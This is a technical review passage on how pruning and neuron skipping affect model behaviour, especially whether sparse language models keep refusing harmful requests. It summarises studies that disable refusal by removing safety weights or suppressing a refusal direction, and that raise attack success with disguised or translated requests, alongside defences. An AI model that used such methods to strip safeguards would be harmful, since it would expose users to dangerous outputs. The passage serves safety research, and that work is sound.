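Two networks that start training from different random weights label some images differently even if neither is pruned. To average out this noise, Hooker and colleagues trained 30 models at each sparsity level. They called an image a pruning-identified exemplar, or PIE, if the label that the pruned models assigned most often differed from the one that the unpruned models assigned most often. Either label may be wrong, so a PIE marks a change in behaviour and not necessarily a new error. They also tested whether each class's accuracy had changed by more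 or less than overall accuracy. The table gives the ImageNet results.

| Weights removed | Accuracy | Classes significantly affected | PIEs | Share of test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.68% | – | – | – |
| 30% | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 | 3.6% |
| 50% | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 | 4.4% |
| 70% | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 | 6.1% |
| 90% | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 | 10.3% |

At 70% sparsity, accuracy fell by less than two points, but more than a third of the classes shifted relative to the average. Some classes gained, but the average loss was much larger than the average gain.

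The figures for 30% sparsity are weaker evidence of damage than they appear. Testing 1,000 classes at the 5% significance level would flag about 50 by chance, not many fewer than the 68 found. Just storing the weights as 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers, which left accuracy at 76.65%, produced 2,019 PIEs. Many of the PIEs at low sparsity are therefore probably borderline images on which any two sets of models would disagree. The increases at 70% and 90% sparsity are too large to explain this way.

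PIEs were hard for the unpruned models too. These models labelled 76.75% of all test images correctly but only 39.81% of the PIEs found at 90% sparsity. To find out why, Hooker and colleagues asked 85 volunteers to describe 1,230 images without telling them which were PIEs.

| Feature of the image | PIEs | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| Shows more than one object | 59.15% | 39.53% |
| Requires telling similar classes apart | 43.55% | 8.9% |
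| Has a wrong or inadequate label | 20.05% | 8.90% |
| Shows the object as a drawing, sculpture or similar | 5.76% | 3.43% |
| Is blurred or otherwise corrupted | 13.72% | 14.37% |

Most of these features make an image ambiguous or hard to classify, and some of the apparent errors are mistakes in the labels. ImageNet's classes all have roughly similar numbers of images, so this result provides little evidence about rare classes.

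In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained models to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond women made up 14% of the training images and blond men 0.85%. Removing 95% of the weights lowered overall accuracy only from 94.73% to 93.39%, but the rate at which models wrongly labelled people as blond rose by about half for men and by 6% for women. The researchers conclude that pruning preserves overall performance by sacrificing performance on rare attributes.

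The full error figures are more mixed. The men wrongly labelled as blond belong to a common group, men with other hair colours. The share of blond people the models missed rose from about 63% to 68% for men, the rare group, and from 19% to 27% for women. Accuracy fell by fewer percentage points for blond men, but they lost a larger share of their correct answers. Total error rose by about a quarter for both sexes.

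### Rare diseases

Medical images are a better test of rarity because some conditions are hundreds of times more common than others. *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (Khalid, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) used two collections. One has 78,506 chest X-rays for training, of which 44,625 show no disease and 88 show pneumomediastinum, or air in the middle of the chest. The other has 21,532 images of skin lesions, from 10,944 of ordinary moles to 203 of dermatofibromas.

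They pruned ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 networks in steps of 5% up to 95% sparsity, with three training runs per setting. They compared magnitude pruning and random pruning with two methods that use gradients, which measure how the model's error responds to small changes in its weights. SNIP keeps the weights that the error is most sensitive to, and GraSP keeps those that most help further training.

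For each condition, Khalid and colleagues measured how well the model ranked images showing it above images that did not, then found the lowest sparsity at which this score had fallen by at least 20%. Rarer conditions generally reached that threshold at lower sparsity and had larger drops in score by 95% sparsity. This held for all four methods, both designs and both collections.

Some conditions did not follow this trend, and SNIP improved some scores at low and moderate sparsity. Random pruning quickly damaged common and rare conditions alike. Khalid and colleagues also examined heat maps of the image regions behind each prediction. The amount these maps changed depended mainly on the pruning method and did not differ consistently between rare and common conditions.

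SNIP preserved performance best overall, but the comparison is uneven. The researchers applied SNIP and GraSP before training the networks on medical images, so training could make up for the missing weights. They applied magnitude and random pruning after training and did not retrain. Most methods that skip neurons during generation also do not retrain the model.

Khalid and colleagues suggest that a network represents a common disease in many overlapping ways and a rare one in few, so pruning is more likely to remove something essential to the rare one. They did not test this directly.

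Rare diseases might also be harder to diagnose. *How Does Pruning Impact Long-Tailed Multi-Label Medical Image Classifiers?* (Holste, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) examined this with chest X-rays. The five rarest classes were 3 to 15 times more common among PIEs than among other images. Six radiologists rated the difficulty of 240 images, giving PIEs an average of 2.5 out of 5 and the others 2.05, a difference that was not statistically significant. But an image that is easy for a radiologist can still be hard for a network that has seen only 88 examples of the disease.

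### When rarity does not predict the damage

Other research suggests that how poorly a model already handles an input matters at least as much as how rare the input is. *Recall Distortion in Neural Network Pruning and the Undecayed Pruning Algorithm* (Good, Lin and colleagues, 2022) found that heavy pruning tends to hurt classes on which the model was already worse than average and to favour the others. Light pruning had the opposite effect.

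Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025), in *As easy as PIE*, looked for PIEs in text using two older kinds of language model, BERT and BiLSTM. They found PIEs in both common and rare classes. The affected texts were only 2 or 3% longer and harder to read than average, and some were very simple. For example, a pruned model classified "There is a woman painting" as contradicting "A woman is painting a mural of a woman's face".

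With factual knowledge, the effect of rarity can reverse. Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, applied 11 pruning and quantization methods to three current chat models. Moderate compression preserved famous and obscure facts about equally well, but more aggressive compression reduced accuracy by a larger proportion on famous facts than on obscure ones. A compressed language model therefore does not always lose its rarest behaviour first.

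### Summaries survive but arithmetic suffers

The studies above concern permanent compression. *Sirius* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested dynamic sparsity by skipping half of the feed-forward neurons in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One version, based on GRIFFIN, used the prompt to choose which neurons to keep and kept the same ones for the whole answer. The other, based on CATS, chose again for each token.

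| Test | Dense | Neurons fixed for the answer | Neurons chosen per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail, word overlap) | 0.124 | 0.114 | 0.117 |
| Questions about a passage (CoQA, F1) | 78.3 | 79.8 | 79.8 |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 75.5% | 38.6% | 58.7% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 56.0% | 20.7% | 45.7% |
| Knowledge questions with written reasoning (MMLU) | 62.3% | 55.6% | 53.0% |

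The fixed version also saves more computation, because it skips part of the gate, which the per-token version has to compute in full.

The problem persisted in a larger model. With fixed neurons, Llama-3-70B-Instruct fell from 90.1% to 74.1% on GSM8K. This is slightly below the dense 8B model's score, even though the sparse 70B model still used more than 40 billion weights.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that dynamic sparsity preserves performance on tasks that depend on understanding the prompt and damages it on tasks that need reasoning or knowledge. The scoring probably exaggerates this difference. The summarization score counts words shared with a reference summary, so one wrong word barely lowers it, while one wrong digit in a GSM8K solution can make the whole answer wrong.

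This happens because a language model generates each token based on the earlier ones, including its own. Suppose a problem asks how many pens remain from 12 boxes of 8 after someone gives away 20. If the model writes that 12 × 8 = 86, it may then correctly subtract 20 and answer 66 instead of 76. Zhou and colleagues found that the sparse model usually followed the same approach as the dense one until it made a small mistake, such as a miscalculation, and then continued coherently as if the error had not occurred.

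Small errors therefore compound. If a solution has $n$ steps and the model gets each right with probability $p$, independently and with no chance to recover, the probability that the whole solution is right is $p^n$. For ten steps, a fall in $p$ from 97.2% to 90.9% would lower the final score from 75.5% to 38.6%, the drop in the table.

Later results show that the damage depends heavily on the method and how it is used. *Batch-wise Adaptive Pruning* (Kim, Takashiro and colleagues, 2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model, trained to reason at length, on mathematics and science problems. At 50% sparsity, its average score fell from 72.7% to 14.6% with GRIFFIN but only to 68.3% with the threshold method TEAL. When the server processed four requests together using one set of neurons for all of them, TEAL's score fell to 14.3%. In that setting, 97% of the answers to one set of mathematics problems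 ended in loops, such as "Wait, 11/36" repeated until the length limit. On short tests of common sense and reading, the same model with TEAL stayed within a point of its dense average.

Training a model to reason does not necessarily make it more sensitive to activation sparsity either. Szatkowski and colleagues found that the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B tolerated sparsity slightly better on GSM8K than the ordinary chat version. The reasoning version lost more on a knowledge test, partly because sparsity made its answers longer, and they hit the length limit.

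### Letting the dense model correct the sparse one

Zhou and colleagues ran the dense model alongside the sparse one and replaced tokens that the dense model found unlikely. Replacing about 6% of tokens recovered most of the lost accuracy on GSM8K, and 11% recovered all of it. But checking every token with the dense model would cancel the saving, and the sparse model's confidence was a poor guide to when a check was needed, because it was often confident in its mistakes. Sirius therefore checks at fixed intervals:

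1. The sparse model writes a block of tokens, typically 16.
2. The dense model reads the block in parallel and calculates the probability it would have given each token. Because generation is memory-bound, this takes little longer than generating one token.
3. Sirius accepts tokens up to the first whose probability is below a threshold, usually 10%. It deletes that token and everything after it, and the dense model writes a replacement.
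4. The dense model's stored attention data replaces the sparse model's for the accepted text, and the sparse model continues from there.

To waste less work, the sparse model can also draft up to eight alternative continuations, and Sirius keeps the one with the longest acceptable run.

When the same neurons were used throughout an answer, Sirius raised the GSM8K score from 38.4% to 70.5%, compared with 75.4% for the dense model. The average share of weights used per token rose from 65% to 71%. Sirius also raised the HumanEval score from 20.7% to 52.4% in this setting. When neurons were chosen for each token, the GSM8K score rose from 58.7% to 72.8% and the share of weights used rose from 76% to 81%.

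The increase in time was larger. On an A100 chip, the dense model took 13.3 milliseconds per token, the sparse model 9.6 and Sirius 11.1, so correction used up about 40% of the time saved. Sirius also needs the full model to stay available, so it can't be used with permanently pruned models.

Nearly all of the gain depended on deleting the text after an error. On a fifth of GSM8K, the score rose only from 36.7% to 38.3% when the dense model added a token at each check without deleting anything, but it reached 65.9% with deletion. This fits the explanation that early errors do harm by affecting the text generated after them.

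Sirius might protect refusal in the same way, by deleting the start of a harmful answer before the user sees it. But it accepts any token that the dense model gives a probability of at least 10%. If the dense model would itself begin a compliant answer 15% of the time, Sirius would keep the sparse model's compliant opening. Zhou and colleagues did not test Sirius on harmful requests.

### Rare, hard and costly inputs

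An input can be rare in the calibration data, hard for the model, or serious to get wrong, and these properties can occur separately. Treating harmful requests as one more kind of unusual input, like the rare diseases, confuses the three.

| Input | Rare in ordinary calibration data | Hard for the dense model | Costly to get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic problem | Depends on the data | Somewhat | Usually not |
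| Plain request for bomb-making instructions | Yes | Usually not | Yes |
| The same request disguised as fiction, code or a puzzle | Yes | Often | Yes |

For learned predictors, the concern was rarity in the calibration data. The medical studies instead varied how often a condition appeared in the model's training data. Magnitude pruning does not use calibration data. The difference matters for refusal because developers deliberately train chat models on harmful requests, so a model may have learned refusal thoroughly even if the web text used to tune a skipping rule contains no examples of it. Engineers can also add refusals to the calibration data.

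Difficulty matters because a small disturbance is more likely to change a close decision than a clear one. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) summarises two quantization studies whose results fit this explanation. In one, 5–13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong while accuracy fell by less than 2%. In the other, which measured social bias, uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times more likely to change than confident ones.

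How much harm an error would do determines how many errors are acceptable. Changing 1% of answers might be tolerable in a summarising tool, but not if those answers are weapons instructions. The potential harm does not make an error more likely, since the usual skipping rules don't factor in the consequences of a mistake.

Plain harmful requests are therefore rare, and mistakes on them have serious consequences, but they are usually easy to handle correctly. If the dense model refuses such a request with near certainty, the evidence on difficulty suggests that moderate skipping will leave the refusal intact. A refusal also needs no long chain of correct steps. But the first few words of a response often determine whether the model refuses. If skipping changes those words into the start of an answer, the model may continue coherently from there, as the sparse Llama did after a miscalculation.

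Refusal of disguised requests is more vulnerable, because the model has to work out what the user wants before it can recognise the harm, and even the dense model may refuse only narrowly. Unusual wording or language could add to the damage. In Hooker and colleagues' 2019 study, models with 90% of their weights removed lost about 5% of their accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures and 8% on brightened ones, but 40% on pictures with a kind of speckled noise. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports that heavy pruning barely lowered a Qwen model's performance in English but caused large losses in Swahili when it had to write its own answers. A request translated into Swahili could plausibly get past a weakened refusal mechanism.

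Weaker understanding can also reduce harm, because a model that cannot work out a request usually cannot fulfil it, as Maddula found with encoded requests. Skipping neurons could therefore make disguised requests succeed less often overall, even while it weakens refusal of those the model still understands.

These cases are good evidence that average accuracy cannot establish that a sparse model still refuses harmful requests. They are much weaker evidence that refusal will fail early, because the image classifiers had no refusal to lose and arithmetic, unlike refusal, requires long chains of dependent steps. At most, they support a tentative prediction that, as sparsity rises, the model will stop refusing requests that the dense model only narrowly refuses, including many disguised ones, before it stops refusing plain ones. An experimenter could test this by grouping harmful requests by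 how often the dense model refuses them over repeated attempts, then measuring each group's refusal rate as sparsity rises.

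## Where refusal is computed and whether it would be skipped

Since 2024, researchers have worked to locate the neurons that produce refusal, mostly to explain why attacks on chat models succeed or to build defences. None of the studies below skipped neurons for speed, so they are indirect evidence about whether skipping would turn a refusal into an answer.

### The refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues compared the internal states of 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. In each model they found a refusal direction, which separates the two kinds of instruction in the internal state and whose strength controls refusal. Suppressing it made the models answer many harmful requests that they had nearly always refused, and strengthening it made them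 refuse harmless requests too. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous.

The direction does not fully account for refusal. With it suppressed, Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of the requests in one test, but to only 22.6% when the developer's standard instructions came before the request. Qwen models showed no such difference.

A single direction also doesn't mean a single neuron. Write $\hat r$ for the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. A feed-forward block changes the strength of refusal by

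$$\hat r\cdot y=\sum_i a_i\,(\hat r\cdot w_i),$$

where $a_i$ is neuron $i$'s activation and $w_i$ its column of outgoing weights. Every active neuron whose outgoing weights point partly along the direction contributes. Suppose that in the four-neuron example from the first section, the refusal direction is the second output. Neuron 4 then contributes 1.5, neuron 3 contributes 0.4, and the other two contribute nothing. Skipping neuron 3 lowers the strength from 1.9 to 1.5, while skipping neuron 4 lowers it to 0.4. Whether the model still refuses depends on how much strength it needs and on what attention and the other layers add. Thousands of neurons could each supply a little of the total, or a handful could supply most of it.

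### The search for safety neurons

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for the parts of Llama-2-chat that matter for refusal but not for ordinary tasks. The paper calls these parts neurons, but they are individual weights. Removing these weights, less than 3% of the total, raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90%. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 58% before the removal and stayed above 50% after it.

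This result depended on the choice of weights. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights that mattered most for refusal, including those also important for ordinary tasks, refusal disappeared but accuracy fell to about 35%. Evidently, many of the weights behind refusal also matter for other tasks.

*Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied whole neurons. The researchers trained Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B to follow instructions, then gave each a round of safety training. That round only rescaled activations, so each neuron's weights kept their meaning. The researchers ranked neurons by how much the safety training had changed their activations, then copied the activations of the top 20,000 from the safety-trained model into the earlier one as it wrote its replies. Those 20,000 were 5.7% of the neurons in Llama2-7B, 4.4% in Mistral-7B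 and 2.9% in Gemma-7B.

With those activations, the earlier model's score from an automatic judge was over 90% of the safety-trained model's. Copying activations from the same number of randomly chosen neurons had no effect. The result is somewhat weaker if we count only the improvement due to safety training. The 20,000 neurons recovered 81% of that improvement for Gemma on the main test and nearly all of it for the other two models. On HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests, they recovered 71–82%.

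The experiment shows that these neurons are nearly enough to produce safe behaviour, but not that a model would stop refusing if it lost a few hundred of them.

### What the 2026 studies add

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tripwire*, use safety neurons for defence. They treat each neuron's two rows of incoming weights separately and test whether the value from each row is higher on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. They discard rows that also respond strongly to exam questions and keep the 2,500 that best distinguish the two kinds of prompt (0.23% of all such rows in Qwen2.5-7B). When a detector flags a request as harmful, the system holds the values from these rows at their average for harmful prompts, which triggers the refusal the model has already learned.

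Over four kinds of attack, this lowered the average attack success rate from 43.0% to 1.1% for Llama-2-7B and from 24.1% to 2.0% for Qwen2.5-7B. Llama-2-7B refused 2.5% of harmless requests and Qwen2.5-7B refused 3.8%. Without the detector, the signal was always on, and these refusal rates rose to 15.0% and 12.5%. A small set of neurons can therefore switch refusal on, but this again doesn't show that refusal depends on those neurons.

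Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, suppressed such neurons in ten models that accept both text and images. They found 48 to 130 safety neurons per model for text requests, about 0.01% of the total. (They also count separate channels within a layer as neurons.) Suppressing these neurons lowered refusal by 9 to 33 percentage points on prompts like those used to find them and by 2 to 21 points on a different set. On a third set, made up of direct harmful requests, refusal fell by 43 points on average, ranging from 8 to 87 points across models. Some models mainly lost stock phrases such as "I cannot" and often still declined in other words.

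Li and colleagues also found backup neurons, which do little until the main ones are suppressed. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they found 76 safety neurons in a first search, another 22 after suppressing those, and 7 more in a third search. A single search would have missed between a fifth and three fifths of the safety neurons, depending on the model.

*Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, AAAI 2026) found a similar pattern with a different tool, sparse autoencoders. These are networks that break a model's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. A feature is a pattern in the internal state, so many neurons may contribute to it. The researchers identified 110 features in Llama-3.1-8B and 2,538 in Gemma-2-2B that together had a large effect on refusal. But 77 of the Llama features and 1,656 of the Gemma features were inactive on the prompts for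 which they appeared to matter. Far more refusals survived when the researchers suppressed only the active features than when they suppressed the whole set. This is probably because the inactive features switch on and take over when the active ones fail.

The table summarises how much of each model these studies linked to refusal.

| Study | What it counted | Amount | What changing it did |
|---|---|---|---|
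| Wei and colleagues | Single weights | Under 3% | Removal raised attack success from 0 to over 90% |
| Chen and colleagues | Neurons | 20,000 (2.9–5.7%) | Copying restored over 90% of the safety score |
| Zhao and colleagues | Rows of incoming weights | 2,500 (0.23% in Qwen2.5-7B) | Activation cut attack success to about 2% or less |
| Li and colleagues | Neurons and other channels | 48–130 (about 0.01%) | Suppression lowered refusal by 9–33 points |
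| Prakash and colleagues | Features | 110 and 2,538 | Suppression led to harmful answers to 70% and 33% of requests |

### Refusal builds up while the model reads

In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (ICML 2026), Hu, Wang and colleagues examined when refusal arises, using pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "How to make a bomb?" and "How to make a cake?". They copied the model's internal state at one token, over three neighbouring layers, from the harmful prompt's run into the harmless one's and checked whether the model now refused to help with the cake.

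Across 40 such pairs, the effect was strongest in the middle layers at the tokens just after the harmful word. In the bomb example, the question mark is one of these tokens. The effect weakened over the following tokens and partly recovered at the last one. It also moved to deeper layers at later tokens. Most earlier work, including the work on the refusal direction, had looked only at the end of the prompt.

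This matters for skipping because many of the savings come from generation, not from reading the prompt. If a system computes every neuron while reading, the dense model builds the refusal signal without interference from skipping, stores it for later tokens, and chooses the first token of the reply. Wrongly skipping neurons after that can still undermine the refusal, because the first token may do little to determine the rest of the reply. Hu and colleagues saw replies that began with "I'm", as a refusal would, and continued with "happy". If the system also skips neurons while reading, errors at just a few tokens could weaken the signal before the reply begins.

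The layers in which neurons are skipped also matter. Zhao and colleagues found that safety neurons are most concentrated in layers 12–16 of the 32 layers in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. NeuroPrefetcher's main setting would skip no neurons in those layers, but its fastest setting starts skipping after layer 14. Chen and colleagues, who defined safety neurons differently, found most of them in the deep layers of Llama-2-7B, so running the early and middle layers in full does not guarantee that safety neurons are kept.

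### The argument that skipping endangers refusal

The argument for expecting refusal to fail before other abilities has four steps:

1. Refusal depends on a small number of neurons.
2. Those neurons are seldom active on ordinary text.
3. The calibration data contain few harmful requests.
4. The skipping rule therefore misses the neurons when a harmful request needs them.

It is fairly well established that a small share of neurons has a large effect on refusal. But a small share can still be many neurons, such as Chen and colleagues' 20,000, and the set has no clear boundary. Harmful and harmless prompts produced statistically different values in almost every neuron, so Zhao and colleagues set a budget of 2,500. The backup neurons also give reason to doubt that losing a few neurons would disable refusal.

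There is much less evidence that safety neurons are mostly inactive on ordinary text. Chen and colleagues repeated their search after training models to be helpful instead of harmless, and found about 15,000 neurons in both sets. These shared neurons had to activate differently for safe and helpful behaviour. If they are often active in ordinary conversation, a predictor will have plenty of examples to learn from. The neurons in *Tripwire* are probably less active on ordinary tasks, partly because Zhao and colleagues discarded those that were not.

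A direct test would record how often each safety neuron passes the skipping rule's cut-off on calibration text and on harmful requests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a related comparison for features, measuring how often each is active on harmful prompts that the model refused and on harmless prompts that it answered. None of these studies ran the direct test.

The claim about calibration data is true of the predictors described earlier, whose training text came mostly from web pages, Wikipedia or benchmark questions. But such text does cover harmful subjects, so an encyclopedia article on explosives might activate some of the neurons that respond to a request for a bomb, even if it would not activate those that produce a refusal. One result from Wei and colleagues suggests that adding refusals to the calibration data could help. When they removed the weights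 that mattered least for refusals, the model kept its accuracy and resisted attacks slightly better.

Even if the first three steps are right, the conclusion does not follow for every skipping rule. A threshold keeps any strongly active neuron, however rare harmful requests were in the calibration text. But a safety neuron may not be strongly active on harmful prompts, even if its value is higher on them. Zhao and colleagues measured values before the activation function. A gate value could rise substantially, from −3 to −1, but SiLU would turn these values into about −0.14 and −0.27, and a threshold might drop both.

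A learned predictor can miss even a strongly active neuron, but it may also work well on prompts unlike those in its training text. Information about harm is easy to find in the internal state it takes as input. Wei and colleagues could tell harmful instructions from harmless ones with over 95% accuracy using the output of a single attention head, for more than half of the heads. Chen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of 1,500 safety neurons at the end of the prompt. It predicted whether the reply would be harmful with 79.4% accuracy on four sets of requests it had not seen. However, a predictor trained only on web text may not have learned to use this information.

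Learned predictors could be especially prone to skipping backup neurons. These neurons are mostly inactive in the dense model, so a predictor trained on that model's activations would learn to skip them. If it also missed the main safety neurons, it could leave the backups off when they were needed to compensate. A method that measures activations as they arise and applies a threshold would not have this problem. This is an inference from how predictors work and still needs testing.

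Removing targeted weights does not show what accidental errors in skipping would do. Wei and colleagues searched for the weights whose removal would harm refusal the most and everything else the least. A rule that dropped 3% of weights at random would remove only about 3% of those weights. When Wei and colleagues did remove weights at random, average accuracy fell below 50% after only 10% were gone, and refusal also weakened noticeably. This looks more like general damage than a selective loss of refusal, although the experiment was not designed to show whether accuracy or refusal failed first.

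Skipping errors fall systematically on neurons with small activations or on neurons whose activity a predictor guesses poorly. If the predictor is especially inaccurate on safety neurons, its errors could unintentionally resemble targeted removal of those neurons. Measuring the predictor's recall on safety neurons during harmful requests could detect this problem, which cannot be seen from the overall sparsity level.

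### One neuron or twenty

How often skipping neurons breaks refusal depends on how many neurons carry it. Suppose a predictor has 80% recall, so it keeps each active neuron with probability 0.8. If a single neuron carries refusal for a given token, the predictor misses that neuron 20% of the time, and refusal fails.

Now suppose that twenty neurons contribute equally and the model refuses as long as at least twelve are computed. Refusal then fails only if the predictor keeps eleven or fewer. If it misses each neuron independently of the others, the probability is

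$$P(\text{failure})=\sum_{k=0}^{11}\binom{20}{k}\,0.8^{k}\,0.2^{20-k}\approx 0.01.$$

The same recall gives a failure rate of 1% instead of 20%, because the predictor keeps sixteen of the twenty neurons on average and rarely keeps fewer than twelve.

But the predictor makes all twenty predictions from the same internal state. If a request is in an unfamiliar language or disguised as a puzzle, that state may be unlike anything in the calibration data, and the predictor may then miss many of the neurons at once. Suppose recall is 85% on nine in ten harmful requests and 35% on the rest. Average recall is still 80%, but refusal almost never fails on the first group and fails about 98% of the time on the second, so the overall failure rate is about 10%.

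| Neurons that carry refusal | How the predictor's errors occur | Refusal fails |
|---|---|---|
| One | Misses it 20% of the time | 20% |
| Twenty, of which twelve are enough | Independently, with 80% recall on every request | 1% |
| Twenty, of which twelve are enough | 85% recall on most requests, 35% on one in ten | 10% |
| Twenty, of which twelve are enough | Keeps all twenty or misses all twenty | 20% |

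In the last case, the extra neurons give no protection. The third case is also worrying because a test using only plain requests would find almost no failures.

Real models are less tidy than either example because neurons contribute unequally, backup neurons may respond, and a refusal takes several tokens. Li and colleagues' results are closer to the many-neuron case, since several models still refused most direct requests after losing all their known safety neurons. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports something closer to the one-neuron case in small models that decline a question instead of giving a wrong answer. Several features accompanied these refusals, but only one, which produces the opening word, was shown to have a causal effect. Another was active in 97% of refusals, yet strengthening it never produced an opening such as "Sorry". These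 refusals differ from safety refusals, however, and a single feature may still draw on many neurons.

### Training that spreads refusal over more neurons

If refusal is fragile because it depends on too few neurons, developers could train the model to use more neurons for it. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, did this with four chat models. While training each model to prefer safe replies, they switched off its known safety neurons in stages, starting with the most important, so that it had to learn to refuse using other neurons. They then switched the original neurons back on, so the model had its old refusal mechanism as well as whatever it had learned. The training used only 1,000 pairs of preferred and rejected replies, plus 1,000 harmless examples to preserve ordinary behaviour.

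They then attacked the models by removing safety neurons or suppressing the refusal direction. The table gives scores from 0 to 1 for how useful the replies to harmful requests were, so lower is safer. Each cell gives the original model's score, then the retrained model's.

| Model | Safety neurons removed | Refusal direction suppressed | Over-refusal, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.80 → 0.08 | 2% → 4% |
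| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.75 → 0.05 | 5% → 1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.57 → 0.30 | 4% → 4% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.70 → 0.09 | 3% → 1% |

The attacker searched for safety neurons again in each retrained model, so the improvement isn't just due to an outdated list. Tripling the number of neurons removed raised the scores only to between 0.25 and 0.39. Scores on four general benchmarks rose or fell by less than four points. Over-refusal also stayed low, although the training data included 150 prompts from the same collection as the 100 used to test it.

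Dashtbani and Dmitrienko ran controls on Gemma to test whether extra safety training alone would have done as well. The score under neuron removal fell from 0.71 to 0.52 after the same training with no neurons switched off, to 0.50 with random neurons switched off, and to 0.23 with the safety neurons switched off. This is good evidence that the model came to rely less on its original safety neurons. The researchers did not directly measure how widely refusal had spread, because current methods for finding safety neurons are not reliable enough.

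The training also helped with disguised requests, such as those that use role play or cite an invented authority. Averaged over ten kinds of disguise, the attack success rate fell from 42–69% in the original models to 13–33%. This could help when neurons are skipped, since refusal is likely to fail first on disguised requests.

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko did not test the retrained models with skipped neurons, and spreading refusal over more neurons might not help with every skipping rule. Suppose one neuron with an activation of 4 carries refusal, and training replaces it with twenty neurons that each have an activation of 0.2 and the same outgoing weights, so the total contribution is unchanged. A predictor that makes independent errors for each neuron would be much less likely to disable refusal, but a threshold of 0.3 would keep the single strong neuron and drop all twenty weak ones.

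## Skipping by threshold: tests on harmful requests

A threshold rule checks values as the model computes them and drops the small ones. If it checks the activations themselves, it cannot miss a neuron that responds strongly to a harmful request, a mistake a learned predictor can make. Thresholding appears to be the only kind of token-by-token skipping that researchers have tested directly on harmful requests. They tested TEAL, which applies a threshold throughout the model.

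### How TEAL and CATS choose what to drop

Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models*, introduced TEAL. (They are a different group from the one behind Deja Vu.) Each layer of a Llama or Mistral model has seven weight matrices, four in the attention part and three in the feed-forward block, and each matrix multiplies a list of $n$ numbers, $x$. For each matrix, TEAL sets a cut-off $t_p$ so that on average a share $p$ of those numbers is no larger than the cut-off in absolute value:

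$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}P(|x_i|\le t_p)=p.$$

During generation, TEAL replaces $x$ with $s(x)$, a copy in which those numbers are zero and the rest are unchanged. The chip then does not have to load the weights that would have multiplied the zeros. In the four-neuron example from the first section, a sparsity level of 50% needs a cut-off of at least 0.1 and below 1.5, and TEAL would drop neurons 2 and 3. TEAL skips neurons in this sense only at the last matrix of the feed-forward block. At the other six matrices, it drops channels of the internal state or of the attention output, so the remaining neurons also work from incomplete input.

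Liu and colleagues estimate TEAL's cut-offs from generic text. A search then divides each layer's sparsity among its matrices by repeatedly raising sparsity in the matrix where doing so changes the layer's output least. The search takes less than an hour on one A100 chip for Llama-3-8B. The cut-offs stay fixed afterwards, so the share of dropped activations varies from prompt to prompt. If a harmful request produces unusually large activations, TEAL drops fewer of them.

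CATS, which Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *CATS*, introduced, applies a threshold only to the gate. It computes the gate value $g_i$ of every neuron in the block, after the SiLU function, and skips the rest of the work for neurons with $|g_i|<t$. For a sparsity level $k$, the cut-off is

$$t=\min\{t' : F(t')\ge k\},$$

where $F(t')$ is the share of gate values no larger than $t'$ in absolute value, measured on 500 samples of training text.

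CATS can drop a strongly active neuron, but only if its gate value is low. This happens because CATS looks only at the gate value, which the block multiplies by a second number to get the activation. With a cut-off of 0.15, CATS drops a neuron with a gate value of 0.1 and a second number of 20, which has an activation of 2, but keeps one with a gate value of 0.5 and a second number of 0.2, which has an activation of only 0.1.

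Lee and colleagues found that at 50% sparsity, Mistral-7B's average over eight benchmarks fell from 69.9% to 68.9% and Llama2-7B's from 65.9% to 64.3%. Generation was about 15% faster. The benchmarks cover common sense, science and reading but not refusal.

Sparsity levels for TEAL and CATS are not comparable, because CATS leaves the gate and attention dense, so skipping half the neurons with CATS leaves out only about a quarter of the model's weights. Liu and colleagues found that at 25% sparsity across the whole model, Llama-3-8B averaged 67.7% on six benchmarks with TEAL and 64.2% with CATS, compared with 68.1% for the dense model. Szatkowski and colleagues also found that, in models below about 30 billion parameters, dropping inputs to the block reduces accuracy no more than dropping gate values.

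### How large the errors are

Liu and colleagues derived the error that a threshold causes in one matrix's output, assuming that weights and activations are independent and follow a normal distribution. As a share of the output's size, the expected error is

$$\sqrt{p-2z\,\varphi(z)},$$

where $z$ is the cut-off divided by the standard deviation of the activations and $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. At 50% sparsity, $z$ is 0.67 and the error is 27%. Dropping half the activations at random would give an error of $\sqrt{0.5}$, or 71%. The threshold does much better because the small activations contribute little to the sum.

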